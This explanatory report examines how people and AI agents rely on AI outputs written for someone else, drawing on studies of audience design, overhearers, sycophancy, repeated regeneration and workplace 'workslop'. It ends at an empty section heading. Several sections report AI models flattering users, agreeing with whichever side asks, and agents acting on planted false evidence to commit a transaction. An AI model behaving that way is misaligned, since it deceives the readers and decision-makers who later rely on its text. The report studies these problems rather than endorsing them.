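# Reliance on AI outputs by people and systems they were not written for

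## Who relies on AI outputs that were written for someone else?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write text in reply to whoever is typing to them. People paste much of that text into reports, forward it to colleagues or feed it into other software, and other readers then use it to make decisions. Those readers did not choose the question and may never see it, and they often cannot tell that an AI system helped produce the text.

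Writing made up 40 per cent of work-related ChatGPT messages, more than any other use, in a study quoted by National Review. The study's writing category includes emails, documents and other communications. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask the system to rework text they supplied, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so colleagues often read text written partly by a person and partly by AI. Neither figure measures how many texts reached a second reader, and the writing category also includes summaries and translations, which many people want only for themselves.

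### Users, senders and third-party readers

The *user* is the person who prompts an AI system and gets its answer. A *sender* passes that answer on, with or without changes. A *third-party reader* relies on an answer that the system addressed to someone else. Senders and third-party readers can be people or AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task over several steps. *Reliance* means acting on an output, or forming a belief based on it, without independently establishing that it is right. A reader who checks every figure in an output against the original invoices is not relying on it, even if they end up agreeing with all of it.

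Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to "make the case for supplier A" and pastes the answer into a shared brief. A finance director relies on the brief to approve the purchase, and an AI purchasing agent then places the order based on that approval. The analyst is the user and becomes a sender by pasting the text. The director and the purchasing agent are third-party readers. This can go badly even if everything in the answer is true, because the director took the one-sided argument the analyst had asked for as an assessment.

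A related problem is that users can rely too heavily on answers to their own questions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept a user's reliance on Claude where the user would endorse it on reflection. That test works for the analyst, who knows where the text came from and can go back and ask for the case against supplier A, but it is little use for the director, who cannot endorse or reject a dependence on a system that the brief never mentions.

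The other related problem is harm to people whom an output describes. If the brief wrongly claims that supplier B is close to bankruptcy, supplier B loses business without having read the brief. The director's loss, by contrast, comes from believing the text, and would be just as large if the false claim were about steel prices and defamed nobody.

### Why most assistants have one user in view

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced the single-user design to the format of chat data and the way developers train on it. A chat model takes in a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source. The usual labels are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the human side and "assistant" for the model's own replies. Because all the humans share one label, when several people take part, the software typically packs their messages into a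 single user message and marks each with a name. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested offered a separate role for each person.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, applies the "user" label both to what end users type and to any other data meant for the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that when another company builds a product on its models, the model cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from that company, or how its messages relate to what that person sees. The model is even less able to identify anyone who receives the output after the end user.

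All of this material goes into one context, the text the model works from when it answers. In the supplier example, the context contains the analyst's request and any attachments. It includes the director's questions and what the director already knows about the suppliers only if the analyst added them.

Training narrows things further. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers to given conversations. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences between answers into a single numerical reward and trains the model to score well on it. Yang and colleagues point out that one number leaves no room for what different users want or for trade-offs between them. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model as too flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y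 adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company explained that it had given too much weight to immediate user ratings, such as the thumbs-up, and that the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere replies. The episode concerned flattery of users, not harm to later readers. But the mechanism affects them too, since a director who regrets a purchase has no way to rate the persuasive brief that an analyst gave a thumbs-up.

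It may seem that better support for several users would take care of this. Yang and colleagues do set out what such support would mean. In the ordinary case the system picks the action $a$ with the highest utility $u(a)$ for a single *principal*, a person on whose instructions and interests it should act. With several principals it should instead maximise a weighted sum,

$$\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a),$$

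where $U_i$ is the utility of user $i$ and $w_i$ the priority that user has, within rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. (Current models manage this unevenly: of the 26 that the team tested, nearly all carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted.) The sum runs over users, however. A director who never opens the assistant has no $U_i$ in it. The director's interests can enter only by way of the analyst's, which is often enough, because most people who write a brief want its readers to decide well. It fails when the analyst wants supplier A to win, or does not think about the reader at all.

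Developers' published rules for their models make a similar distinction, with some allowance for outsiders. Askell and colleagues count Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users as principals, and they mostly use "helpfulness" to mean helping principals. Claude should still consider the interests of third parties. For instance, it should be honest with the other side in a negotiation and should not produce deceptive essays or summaries. But its duty to volunteer useful information is to the user.

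OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version is based on what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi judges that the order in which instructions override one another is fundamentally unchanged. One of the document's five values is care, which extends to people affected by the model's work. The reported guidance on messages to other people covers privacy and outright lying. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and the model should mention dietary restrictions without revealing the user's pregnancy. In another example, a user wants an airline to cancel a $150 change fee, and ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family to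 qualify for the airline's exception. Neither example covers a text that is one-sided but not false, like the one the director has.

Both sets of rules allow a request to "make the case." OpenAI lets users ask explicitly for a particular perspective, though the model should not guess at one from what it thinks the person wants to hear, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. Askell and colleagues hold that a persuasive essay written on request is a performative assertion rather than a lie, because both speakers know it does not directly express the writer's own view. This seems right for the analyst and the assistant, but the director is not part of their exchange. If the analyst pastes the text without the request, the director cannot tell that it was written to persuade, and it reads as a sincere recommendation. Askell and colleagues allow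 that Claude might add a caveat to such an essay, but the analyst can delete it.

### Three routes to other readers

AI outputs reach third-party readers mainly through shared documents, group conversations and *agent pipelines*, in which each AI agent works from the previous agent's output. These routes differ in who knows that AI was involved and who can ask the system questions.

The user who shares a document knows how it was produced, but other readers have to be told. Only the user can return to the original conversation and ask why the answer left something out. The director can question the analyst, who may not know, or paste the brief into a new conversation and ask about it there, but that conversation will contain only the finished text and not the request behind it. Some platforms let a user share the conversation itself, so another person can read the request and question the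 system, which they can't do when they receive only a paragraph pasted into a brief.

AI use is more open in group conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI began piloting group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shows Off Rapid Shipping Pace With Group Chat Pilot*. People bring others into one ChatGPT conversation and ask the system for help with shared tasks such as planning a holiday. A member who silently acts on the answer to someone else's question is still a third-party reader, but everyone in the chat can see which messages come from the system and challenge them. Readers lose this advantage when someone copies the answer out of the chat. The advantage is also weaker in meetings, where an AI note-taker may run in the background and platforms differ in how they notify the people present.

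In an agent pipeline, whoever set it up knows that AI is involved, but there may be no human in the conversation. The agents can question one another only if the designer gave them a way to do so. Askell and colleagues say that when one instance of Claude directs others, it should treat what they return as information, not as instructions. This rule covers who may give orders, but the receiving model must still judge whether the information is correct, and it is supposed to trust an established programming tool more than an unreliable website. Agents may also be authorised to spend money. OpenAI's revised document includes a case in which a user has allowed ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, as Clubic reports. A purchasing agent with a similar mandate could confirm that the director approved supplier A and that the price was within the limit, then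 place the order, with nothing in its task that would lead it to check the analyst's request.

### What researchers have studied

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of what happens when single-user assistants come to involve other people. It is a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without estimating the size of effects. The team searched five databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 3,470 by title and abstract and read 237 in full. They kept 48 and added ten from Google Scholar and from following citations, for a total of 58 studies. The literature is young, and 38 of the studies date from 2026 and 30 are preprints.

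The team drew 118 "risk instances" from these studies, each the smallest traceable case in which an assistant organised around one user came to involve another person and a risk followed. One researcher did the first coding, two others checked it against the texts, and all three settled doubtful cases together. The studies' own data supported the risk in 94 instances, and the other 24 rest on argument or illustration.

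Chen and colleagues found five ways other people become involved. First, people share an assistant or an account. Second, an assistant communicates with others or acts towards them on its user's behalf. Third, separate users depend on common infrastructure, such as a memory store. Fourth, information about people who do not use the assistant reaches it through the user's emails and files. Fifth, microphones and cameras pick up people nearby. The supplier brief is closest to the second case, although there the analyst passes it on.

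The risks themselves fall into five domains, with each instance in one domain only.

| Risk domain | Instances | Supported by the study's own data | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information boundaries between people | 52 | 36 | One person's private information reaches another |
| Authority and control of resources | 21 | 18 | The assistant obeys the wrong person or acts without valid approval |
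| Attribution and turn-taking | 20 | 17 | The assistant confuses speakers or interrupts |
| Coordination of group tasks | 17 | 15 | A plan omits someone's preferences or constraints |
| Social and situational disruption | 8 | 8 | Visible AI use strains relations between people |

The team made 123 assignments of people to roles in these cases, since an instance can involve more than one role. A third of these assignments (41) were for recipients or conversation partners, who dealt with the user through messages or actions that an assistant mediated. These people are the best placed to rely on an output, but many of the studies are about an assistant giving a recipient information it should have withheld.

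Information boundaries and turn-taking account for 72 of the 118 instances (61 per cent). None of the five domains is about a reader who believes something false, though a few findings are close to this. In one study, agents that gathered information from several colleagues sometimes stopped before asking everyone they needed to, and returned incomplete or incorrect results. In another, agents acted on planted false evidence and went on to commit a transaction based on it, which is similar to what the purchasing agent does with a one-sided brief.

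Chen and colleagues' counts do not show that misplaced reliance is rare. They warn that the counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, not how often a risk occurs or how serious it is. Their criteria also excluded studies in which AI agents interact only with one another, which removed much of the work on agent pipelines. They did not search systematically for legal cases or industry reports, which would be more likely to reveal costly decisions based on someone else's AI output and any disputes over liability for them.

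## What does a reader miss by not having taken part in the conversation?

The finance director in the supplier example sees a few paragraphs in favour of supplier A. The analyst saw the whole exchange, including the request to "make the case", the messages before it, the drafts the analyst rejected and perhaps a warning at the end. All of that affects how much weight the paragraphs deserve. The director could ask the analyst about it, but will only do so if they suspect something is missing.

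### What stays behind when someone copies an answer

The request matters most, because it determines what a reader can conclude from an omission. If the analyst asked "Which supplier should we choose?", a competent answer would mention it if supplier B were cheaper, so a reader could take the lack of any such remark as a sign that B is not cheaper. The reader could not infer this if the analyst had asked the AI to "make the case for supplier A".

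Earlier messages can have the same effect. Suppose the analyst had told the assistant to ignore delivery times because the warehouse was full until spring. The final answer compares the suppliers on price alone, without repeating the reason. The analyst reads it correctly, but a plant manager who needs steel in January does not.

The analyst can at least remember the request and the earlier messages, but other influences are hidden from the user too. Klem and Peters (2026) point out in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that consumer chatbots often add system instructions and memory features. Models also infer things about the person typing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small forum study of one 3-billion-parameter model, found that the model's internal activity distinguished children, adolescents, adults and older adults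 by their conversation alone. When a new person took over partway through without saying so, the activity usually matched the new age group within a turn or two. Yet when the experimenter asked the model for the user's age group, it mostly answered "child", whoever was typing. The director may therefore not learn much by asking the assistant what it had assumed about the analyst.

System instructions can change an answer a great deal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4-mini held up when a user repeatedly pushed a wrong or alternative answer to factual questions. The model was right 81.9 per cent of the time when instructed to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent when instructed to put agreement first. Few deployers would give that last instruction outright, but the other two results still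 differ by about 22 percentage points. A director who knows which model the analyst used, but not what instructions it had, cannot tell how easily it gave way.

Copying removes more material. An assistant may end its answer with a note that the prices are from last year, and the analyst may paste only the paragraphs above it. *Hedges*, words that mark a claim as uncertain or limited in scope, can also disappear from the text itself. Two people in conversation drop hedges such as "sort of" once they have settled on a name for something, as Galati and Brennan (2010) describe. This does little harm between them, because both were there when the name was still provisional.

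A summary can do the same thing to a claim. "Supplier A delivered early on three of the four orders we examined" becomes "supplier A delivers early", and a result from four past orders is now a statement about the supplier in general. The analyst, having read the longer version, can supply the limits from memory. The director cannot, and the shorter sentence gives no sign that it ever had any. (Further rewriting by other AI systems can add to the loss.)

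### What overhearers understand

Psychologists have measured the disadvantage of not taking part in a conversation. In a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, a speaker described picture cards so that a partner, the addressee, could pick out the same cards in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Overhearers, who heard every word but could not speak, tried to match the cards too.

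*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which addressees matched cards almost perfectly. Overhearers got about 80 per cent right in the first round and about 90 per cent by the fourth. "Late overhearers", who listened to recordings that began at the third round, did worst, at 68 to 73 per cent, even when they could stop and restart the tape.

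The usual explanation is that a speaker and an addressee work together, checking until both have enough evidence that they mean the same card. An overhearer who is still puzzled when the addressee says "got it" has to guess or fall behind. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes the people talking as constructing an understanding and the overhearer as only consuming the product. The late overhearers had also missed the rounds in which the pair agreed on names.

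*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair in an earlier matching study who needed 54 words and six turns to identify an abstract figure that looked like someone climbing stairs. By the sixth round, the speaker said "stair climber" and the partner said "okay". Anyone who arrived then would have to work out which figure the name referred to.

Speakers can make up for what a listener missed if they know the listener is new, but a pasted AI answer stays the same for every reader. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark had each speaker play six rounds of a figure-description game with one partner and then switch to another. The first round with the new partner took 70 seconds on average if that person had sat beside the speaker as a silent participant, 128 seconds if they had watched everything by video from the next room, and 196 seconds if they knew nothing of the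 earlier game. People who had sat in the room and heard the talk without seeing the figures did no better than newcomers, at 217 seconds. Speakers explained more to the video watchers than to the silent participants, even though they knew both had received the same information.

Some of this carries over to writing. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed outsiders the written chat from similar games and asked them to choose the right image out of 12. The outsiders were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing, but the original players did better. Outsiders found a description much easier when it resembled the ones other groups had used, which suggests that a group's private shorthand is harder for outsiders to understand, though rarely impossible.

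An AI-written brief is in some ways easier to follow than these games, because it is usually in ordinary prose rather than two people's nicknames for shapes, and the reader can reread it or look things up. *Remembering conversation in group settings* reports that overhearers remember less of a conversation afterwards, but that hardly matters to someone with the document open. However, the late overhearers still had trouble even though they could pause and replay, so extra time does not fully substitute for having been there.

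Like the overhearers, the brief's readers cannot ask a follow-up question in the original conversation. If they could ask "standard terms for whom?" there, the reply would take account of everything said so far.

A more basic difference is that the card games only test understanding, and an outsider who misunderstands picks the wrong card. The director may understand every sentence of the brief and still trust it too much. The overhearer experiments are good evidence that outsiders understand less, but they do not measure misplaced trust, which is probably the larger problem for AI outputs.

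### Text fitted to the person who asked

People write differently when they know that someone else will read what they write. Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013), in *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, asked 100 students to describe 18 abstract shapes in writing, either for themselves or for one, four or nine other people. The students wrote more for others than for themselves, but the number of others made no difference. Rogers and colleagues also cite earlier work in which friends understood descriptions meant for them better than strangers did. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, used the term "audience design" for the way speakers fit what they say to what a particular listener already knows, which the listener relies on them to do.

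Language models also adjust what they write to the user. In 2025, Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues, in *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, asked three models to describe photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. In one version of the prompt, the user lived and worked in the city shown. The other version was identical except that the user lived in an isolated region outside the United States and had never been abroad. All three models wrote longer descriptions for the outsider, with a smaller share of proper nouns, such as the names of buildings.

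| Model | Words for a local | Words for an outsider | Proper nouns for a local | Proper nouns for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 87.9 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 125.9 | 164.8 | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 4% | 1% |

Using names the user already knows helps the user but can leave a later reader lost. If a New Yorker forwards a description written this way to a cousin abroad, the names will mean nothing to the cousin. In a business brief, the names might be internal project codes or the analyst's abbreviations.

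Ryskin and colleagues also tried a prompt asking for a description that the user could remember and retell to other people, who were either in the user's remote region or familiar with the city. The difference in proper nouns grew, with GPT-4o's share at 4.4 per cent for the local user and 0.3 per cent for the outsider. A few words about who will read the text next may therefore change it. But in both versions the later readers knew about as much as the user did, so the experiment did not test how well a model writes for a reader who knows less than the person asking. When the user wanted enough detail to draw the scene, the difference in length disappeared for two of the three models. These models are now old, and newer ones may adapt more finely, but that would help later readers only when the prompt mentions them.

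In longer exchanges, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo also gave shorter descriptions of the same pictures as the conversation went on. Ryskin and colleagues found that this depended partly on whether the user's own messages were getting shorter, so it may be closer to imitation than to the growing shared understanding that led the pair to "stair climber". Either way, someone who receives only the last answer doesn't have the fuller description, which appeared several messages earlier.

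### Agreement that a reader cannot detect

The director may also be reading what the analyst wanted to hear. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or reassure its user when a more critical answer would be better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 based on posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the forum's consensus was that they had (Stanford University, 2026).

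Klem and Peters took disputes from the same forum and presented each one twice, once from each side. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for a one-word verdict on whether the person asking was at fault. A model counted as sycophantic if it cleared both sides of the same dispute. DeepSeek did this in 43 per cent of disputes through its consumer website and in 82.3 per cent through its API, the connection that software developers use. Across all the forms of sycophancy they tested, however, the consumer versions were usually more sycophantic.

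Two employees in a dispute might each ask the same AI system about it and forward their manager an answer that clears them. Either answer alone looks like a neutral outsider's opinion. Only a manager who receives both can tell that the answers favored whoever was asking.

A third-party reader therefore cannot detect sycophancy from the answer alone. Researchers detect it by comparing an answer with the question, or with the answer to a differently worded question. The human annotators who checked the automatic scoring for Klem and Peters also had each user's prompt. The director has only the answer. Users have the prompt, but they are also unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026).

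A reader who wasn't part of the conversation can miss clues in the AI's tone about how reliable its answer is. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) links a friendlier manner to less reliable answers, so gushing praise might put an alert reader on guard. But an analyst who pastes the AI's argument into a brief will normally leave out the praise.

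The director can't simply discount every AI endorsement by a standard amount, because the right discount depends on how the user worded the request. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 questions on debatable topics and turned each into ten matching statements, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Two AI graders scored three models' replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose further when the user expressed a belief or a firm conviction, and when the claim began with "I". A user who asks "Is A the better supplier?" can therefore get quite a different brief from one who writes "I'm convinced A is the better supplier".

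Even a reader who knows which answer the user preferred can't tell from that alone whether it made the model more or less likely to agree. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement was 24 points higher on average than with a neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the question with "right?" signals much the same preference, but it made many recent models agree less often. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after the user said they had settled on an option.

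The effects may well differ in size for a supplier brief, since Parikh allowed only yes or no answers on matters of preference. But because they can go in either direction, a director who learns that the analyst favoured supplier A from the start still cannot simply correct for it, not knowing whether the assistant leaned towards that view or away from it. Dubois and colleagues found that having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Only the person who writes the prompt, or the company that runs the assistant, can apply this remedy.

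### Answers chosen from several tries

Even a model with no tendency to flatter can mislead a later reader if the user asks more than once. Suppose it endorses a true claim 90 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent of the time. If a reader who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false sees one endorsement, their confidence in it should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent.

Now suppose the user asks up to three times, stops as soon as the model endorses the claim, and passes on only that answer. The chance of at least one endorsement in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance on a single try. For three tries this gives

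$$1-0.1^3 = 0.999 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-0.7^3 = 0.657$$

for true and false claims respectively. The reader's justified confidence falls to 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.657), about 60 per cent. Nothing in the text has changed.

| Tries the user allows | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Reader's justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 60% |
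| 5 | over 99.9% | 83.2% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.2% | 51% |

The user, by contrast, saw two refusals and then an endorsement, and should be only about 6 per cent confident that the claim is true, because that sequence is far more common for false claims (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147) than for true ones (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009). The discarded drafts were the best evidence available, and the reader never sees them. The user need not be dishonest. People regenerate answers that seem muddled or seem to miss the point, and an answer they disagree with can easily seem to miss the point.

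The calculation assumes that, among true claims and among false ones, the verdict on one try doesn't affect the chance of agreement on the next. If a model gave the same verdict every time, the 75 per cent would stand. Real models probably fall between these two cases. But users who try again often reword the request, and the results from Dubois and colleagues and from Parikh suggest that some rewordings make agreement more likely. With three tries, the model already endorses almost every true claim at least once, so extra agreement would mostly add endorsements of false claims and push the reader's confidence below 60 per cent.

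### When an outside reader judges better

The user is not an ideal judge of an answer either, and may be a worse one than the outsider. Naveed and Fain ran experiments in which about 400 people discussed policy questions with an AI or got its comments on emails they had written. Participants rated the version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, and as less trustworthy than the model with no special instructions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants likewise rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more. The director did not write the request and may not care which supplier wins, so an answer that flatters the analyst's judgement is less likely to sway the director.

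The Reddit cases also suggest that detachment helps. Strangers with no stake in a quarrel found fault with the person posting, while the models' answers often favored that person. But those strangers had read the poster's own account, which is roughly what the models received as a prompt, and the director gets the answer without the account. Detachment probably helps most when the reader can also see the question.

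Expertise is a more dependable advantage. In the example of the user who tries up to three times, an experienced buyer who gives the claim only a 10 per cent chance before reading the brief should raise that to about 14 per cent after seeing the endorsement, while a reader with no prior view should settle on 60 per cent. An experienced buyer may also notice that a comparison of steel suppliers has nothing on delivery times, and ask why. But experience won't reveal that supplier B offered the analyst a discount last week if the brief leaves it out.

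## What happens when colleagues pass AI-written documents to one another?

When a buyer notices that the brief has nothing on delivery times, the analyst could have caught the gap before sending it, and probably faster. Suppose the brief contains a dozen prices. The analyst has the invoices open and could check every price against them in half an hour. The director and three colleagues would each need an hour, because they would have to find the invoices first. If all four check, they spend four hours on work the analyst could have done in thirty minutes. It is also quite possible that nobody checks, because each of them assumes somebody else has.

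Colleagues sent each other careless work long before chatbots. But a long, tidy document used to take time to write, so a reader could assume that its author had spent at least a few hours thinking about the subject. An AI assistant can now produce such a document in a minute, so the reader can no longer assume this.

### What a polished draft used to tell the reader

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. It works when good workers can produce it more easily than bad ones, so it stops working when everyone can produce it without effort.

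The best measurements come from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs by submitting a written proposal and a price. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job advertised, and used click data to estimate how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models became widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised the chance of being hired by as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where most prices were between $30 and $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because applicants who wrote better-tailored proposals tended to put in more effort, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models became widely used, employers would pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would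 finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them.

The loss also affects people who still do the work themselves. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent after the site launched its AI cover-letter tool in April 2023. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers gave more weight to applicants' work histories instead. Office readers can similarly rely on an author's reputation when they judge a brief, but this disadvantages a new analyst who checks everything and has no reputation yet.

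The evidence from offices comes mainly from workers' own accounts. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work conducted by Anthropic's automated interviewer. In 344 cases, workers took care that a text still sounded like them or that they could defend it, while in 464 they let AI obscure these things. But workers avoided letting AI hide how much effort, attention or uncertainty lay behind their work in only 50 cases, and allowed it in 822. These counts exclude accounts in which a worker did both. One person described stripping the filler from AI-written reports and perhaps adding a grammatical mistake, so that colleagues would know a human was involved.

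For a later reader, the hidden uncertainty may matter most. A junior analyst who was unsure about steel prices would once have written a hesitant paragraph, and a manager might have asked about it. With an assistant's help the paragraph comes out as confident as the rest. (A language model did most of the coding of these interviews, though it agreed fairly well with two human coders on a sample of 50.)

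### The workslop surveys

In 2025, researchers at Stanford and BetterUp popularised the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes BetterUp as a leadership coaching platform. Two sets of survey results are in circulation, and people often confuse them.

| | First survey | Later preprint |
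|---|---|---|
| Respondents (full-time US desk workers) | 1,150 | 962 |
| Had received workslop | 40%, in the past month | 38% |
| Had sent some | | 52.7% |
| Time lost by recipients | Nearly 2 hours per incident | About 3.4 hours a month |
| Estimated cost | $186 a month per person | |

The first column comes from BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, which also estimates that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year. Respondents estimated that 15.4 per cent of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

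Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, explains that the researchers estimated these costs from the time people said they had spent and the salaries they reported. ITPro's *Why AI 'workslop' is bad for employees and costs businesses millions* adds that the company-wide figure assumes 41 per cent of staff are affected. For 10,000 employees over a year, that gives 10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12, or about $9.15 million. The $186 must therefore be the monthly cost for each *affected* employee, although many reports give it as the cost for every employee. Averaged over the whole staff, the cost is about $76 a month per employee.

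The second column comes from the preprint *Workslop*, whose sample was representative of American desk workers. People were more likely to have sent workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over whether to use it, worked somewhere that encouraged its use, or felt unsafe speaking up at work. An example is an analyst whose manager wants more AI use and who is afraid to admit being out of their depth. The 3.4 hours are about 2 per cent of a full-time working month.

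The two results agree closely, but they may not be independent. Another page, BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, repeats the first survey's main figures with a sample of 1,004, and reports that 53 per cent of respondents admitted sending workslop. That is almost exactly the preprint's figure, so the samples may well overlap.

There are other reasons for caution. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and a bad document may itself have prompted the guess, so some of the "workslop" may have been ordinary bad writing. They also estimated from memory how long it took to deal with. Nobody compared the hours recipients lost with the hours senders saved, though BetterUp reports that each incident took about 20 minutes longer to resolve than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. BetterUp also sells the coaching it recommends as a remedy. These weaknesses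 don't show that the problem is imaginary, and more than half of desk workers would be unlikely to admit to something that did not happen, but the dollar figures are rough.

A much larger survey supports this account of how senders behave. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that more than half had presented AI-generated content as their own. Readers often receive text that its sender has neither checked nor labelled, though this can be harmless, as with a party invitation.

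### What recipients expect of the sender

For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and then surveyed others in July and August 2026, receiving 1,534 usable responses from 20,000 invitations. One optional question asked what was good and bad practice when a co-worker used AI on work that reached the respondent, and it drew 991 answers that the team could classify.

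The answers fell into four groups: what a sender should do before passing work on, what the sender should disclose with it, the burden on the reader when the sender does neither, and what the sender needs before using AI at all, such as knowledge of the project and permission to use the data. An answer could fall into more than one group. These are the ones most relevant to reliance.

| What respondents raised | Share of 991 answers |
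|---|---|
| The sender should read the work and verify it | 63.6% |
| The sender should be able to judge it and answer for it | 21.8% |
| The sender's saved effort should not become the reader's work | 18.9% |
| The sender should challenge the model's answers | 16.6% |
| Readers end up searching the text for signs of human care | 15.0% |
| The sender should say that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
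| The sender should say what they checked | 4.8% |
| A "please verify" label is not enough | 1.4% |

People mentioned reading and checking more than five times as often as disclosing AI use. The question was open, so some of the 88 per cent who didn't mention disclosure may still want it. Even so, it makes sense that checking came up more often. The director loses little by not knowing who drafted the sentences if the analyst has verified every price. But if nobody has, learning that an AI wrote them gives the director a reason to worry, and the director still won't know whether the prices are right.

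People who share AI-written work need to be able to explain it as well as check it. The analyst might confirm every price and still be unable to explain why the brief compares suppliers over two years and not five. One respondent expected a co-worker to explain any unclear part instead of saying that the AI had generated it. Another wrote a document, received a co-worker's AI summary of it, and then had to tell the co-worker whether the summary was right.

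Fifty respondents saw no need for special disclosure or argued that the obligation was instead to use AI, with some calling it irresponsible not to. Senders also have a reason not to disclose AI use, since admitting it can make readers trust them less.

Only 14 people objected to the label "please verify". One complained that senders who attach it are "subcontracting the work to ME". Readers learn from the label that nobody has checked the text, but not which parts are doubtful. They then have to spend time on checking that the sender chose not to do, and they usually have less to check with.

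The label is at least honest, and a director is better off getting an unchecked brief with it than without it. But respondents seem to resent that colleagues add the warning instead of doing the work. They were more welcoming of rough drafts that came with a clear account of their state. One gave the example of a colleague who says a prototype is a quick AI-coded attempt, asks for opinions, and names what they will validate before the next version.

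These findings all come from one technology company, where about 70 per cent of respondents used AI several times a day. Respondents described what they wanted, but they may act differently when a deadline is close, both in how they treat colleagues' work and in how they prepare their own. People in offices where AI is rarer may well care more about disclosure.

### Do readers notice, and do they check more closely?

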